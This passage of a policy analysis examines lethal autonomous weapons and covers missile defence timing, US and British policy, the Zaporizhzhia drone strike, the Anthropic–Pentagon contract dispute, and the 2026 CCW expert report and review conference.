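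Missile defence is the standard case. In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 9 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second, so the crew has 30 seconds. If the gun needs 15 seconds to aim and fire, and an officer needs 20 seconds to read the display and approve, the approval comes five seconds too late. The crew can instead judge the situation beforehand and switch the weapon on only while it is needed. A shield can restrict its fire to an area around the ship and to objects that behave like missiles.

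Those limits must exclude everything the crew does not want to hit. A limit on speed alone might not protect an airliner, which cruises at about 250 metres a second, so the crew must also know what else is flying nearby.

The ICRC (2026) would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks or warships. It would exclude objects that become military objectives through their use, such as a requisitioned lorry, because that use can end while the weapon is searching. Like the ICRC, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots would ban some weapons and restrict others. Its ban would cover weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

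### Speed, jamming and adversaries

The American doctrine for joint targeting makes a case for letting learned systems do more than advise. The Pentagon revised it in April 2026 but did not publish the new edition, which Bloomberg obtained. According to NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Its new chapter on the future warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

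Defence secretary Pete Hegseth made a related argument on 30 September when he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

On this view, a force that waits for an officer's approval will lose to one that does not. Jamming strengthens the argument, because a weapon that needs approval over a radio link stops working when the enemy cuts the link. A ban would also bind only those who obey it. The revised doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

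### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

A case from Ukraine may show such delegation in practice. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and experts concluded that the drone had chosen its own final target.

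The experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and that onboard software then looked for an object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. The drone was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator. It carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the experts could read the terrain images and the code, which they said showed the types of target the drone was trained to attack.

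The missing antenna is weak evidence by itself because, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, a drone without one could be following a programmed route. The code is much stronger evidence, but it comes from investigators on one side of the war. The New York Times reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer they photographed was its product. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

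The drone apparently never reached the object it had selected. It failed to get round a building beside the petrol station and exploded there, according to The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона*. The deaths therefore do not show that the software mistook people for a propane tank, and may have resulted from poor navigation and the human decision to send an armed drone to a petrol station where people were present. But if the account is right, nobody could see the people or call the drone off at the end of its flight.

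### What the evidence shows on the main disputes

The disagreement over limiting learned systems to advice depends partly on whether human approval adds judgement at operational speed. The experiments on advice about killing and aircraft recognition suggest that approval can add judgement when people are able to check the answer themselves, but adds little when they cannot. No force has published how often its officers reject wrong targets under pressure. Officers usually have time to find a second source for a planned attack, but when a missile is incoming they have no time and little to consult.

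People also disagree about whether lawful targets can be specified in advance. This can be done fairly well by area, period or a type of object that has no civilian version, but nobody has shown how to specify direct participation in hostilities or excessive harm. If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone at Zaporizhzhia was restricted to one place and one type of object, the propane tank, and three civilians still died because propane tanks are ordinary civilian objects and people stand near them. How well limits on place and type work therefore depends on the judgement of whoever chooses them.

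Article 49 of Additional Protocol I applies the same rules to defence and attack. In practice, the two differ because an incoming missile has nobody on board, approaches quickly and will do harm if the crew waits, whereas a planned attack can usually be postponed. But a defensive purpose does not make a system safe. The Patriot batteries in Iraq and the *Vincennes* were defending themselves or others when they shot down crewed aircraft. Autonomy is therefore easiest to justify for stopping uncrewed munitions in a space without civilian or friendly traffic, which excludes much of what armed forces call defence.

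The evidence is thinnest on whether requiring people to select targets loses battles. The American doctrine says only that war "may" require complete autonomy, and nobody has published a comparison of similar operations with and without human selection of targets. Ukraine provides some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, because drones changed the war there while people were still selecting targets. Reuters attributes about 70 per cent of Russian casualties to drones, and Meduza reports that until recently both sides used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator had chosen it.

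The same practice weakens the argument from jamming. If an operator chooses a vehicle while the link works, software can guide the drone for the last kilometre without a signal. This justifies delegating the guidance but not the selection. However, nobody can cancel the attack after the link fails, and the practice does not help if the link fails before the drone finds anything. Both sides evidently expect an advantage from delegating selection too. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones around Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select targets in occupied Crimea. But testing shows only that militaries hope for an advantage, and in the one well-described result, the explosion was beside the wrong building.

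### American and British policy

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the definition of an autonomous weapon in the directive's 2023 version as the most commonly cited. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, so American policy already treats missile defence as a special case.

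That directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of Bloomberg's report. The deadline fell in September, but there appears to be no public account of a revised directive.

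The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 covers decision support as well as weapons. Davidovic reports that it calls for AI agents at every stage from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Within days, the department's innovation unit offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. On 25 June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to give commanders options faster. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Davidovic doubts this arrangement, in which agents prepare the evidence and a person decides.

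The new command is still being set up. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the command's planners had received deadlines, two months after Hegseth's announcement.

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also raised the question of delegation. Anthropic supplied Claude but prohibited its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in early 2026, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that more reliable models could in principle overcome. The restrictions did not stop the Pentagon from using Claude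 inside Maven, because there it helped staff prepare targets and did not fire weapons by itself.

A supplier's terms can therefore restrict a government more tightly than the government's own directive does. But they are a weak safeguard, because the government can pressure the supplier or switch to another, and the public usually cannot read the contract.

British policy leaves similar room for delegation. The defence ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. In 2023 a House of Lords committee called for human control throughout the life of such a weapon. Ministers could relax the human selection of targets through their interpretation of "context-appropriate", without amending the policy.

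### The experts' text on human judgement and control

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

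The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling Text* from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS would forbid using lethal autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or using them where nobody can limit their effects as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", wording that supporters of very different arrangements can accept. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked at an earlier session whether people could exercise such control before the system selected and engaged a target. If they can, a commander who sets limits in the morning may meet the requirement.

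The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told delegates (United Nations, 2026). The report keeps the principle that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that pressure from states including the United States and Russia led to cuts covering ethical considerations, design and development, and the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The July draft had contained those four requirements, and the ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep them.

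The American and Russian delegations also had a more specific safeguard removed, a requirement that a person verify any military target identified by AI before a strike. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи* relays this from The Washington Post, which cited three people familiar with the closed meetings. They said that the two delegations proposed amendments for about 15 hours on the last day, and that each had roughly ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries had. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* covers the same report, but its headline is misleading because the experts' text is not binding and so did not relax any existing rule.

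The deletion still matters because the verification clause would have come close to requiring approval for each target. Without it, the text is compatible with autonomy inside limits that people set in advance. Türkiye stated that reading before the text was adopted. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, its delegate said the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Türkiye also interprets one of the paragraphs on control as allowing autonomous functions within mission limits that a person has already authorised.

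### The review conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a review conference every five years. The 2021 conference failed to open negotiations on new law, which 40 countries were calling for. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel. By September 2026 Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, a majority of the membership but well short of consensus. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the next conference opened on 16 November, Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

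The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group of experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal force, which could include a binding protocol. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

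Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and asked states to act on a resolution that 163 of them had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but any state that opposes binding rules can still prevent the CCW from adopting them in 2028.

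Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The experts' chair, Robert in den Bosch, mentioned the risk of such a breakaway treaty in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. A breakaway treaty could set stricter rules, but the states developing most of these weapons would probably stay out.

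### Whether these texts cover decision support

Most of these texts concern weapons, so software that only ranks or recommends targets usually falls outside them.

| Text | Status | Software that only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | American policy, under revision | Outside, because it is not a weapon system |
| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | American policy | Included, with the aim of expanding its use |
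| Experts' final report (September 2026) | Not binding | Outside, unless the system can also engage targets |
| ICRC treaty proposals | Proposal | Outside |

The experts' working definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The word "identify" went back into the draft in early 2026, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records a concern that it would narrow the definition. If a system must perform all three functions to count, each added function excludes more systems. Lavender and Gospel, as their users described them, identify and select targets but cannot engage them, so they would fall outside the definition. The general law of attack would still bind anyone who acts on their output.

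The chair's explanation on the last day makes the boundary less convenient for armed forces. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals to base it on purpose or primary function. He added that a system is still covered if people specify only a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack. On that reading, a Patriot battery would probably count even in manual mode, because its operators can switch it to automatic fire. A ranking system connected to a weapon might also count if staff could turn off its authorisation gate in the settings, even if an officer had approved every attack so far.
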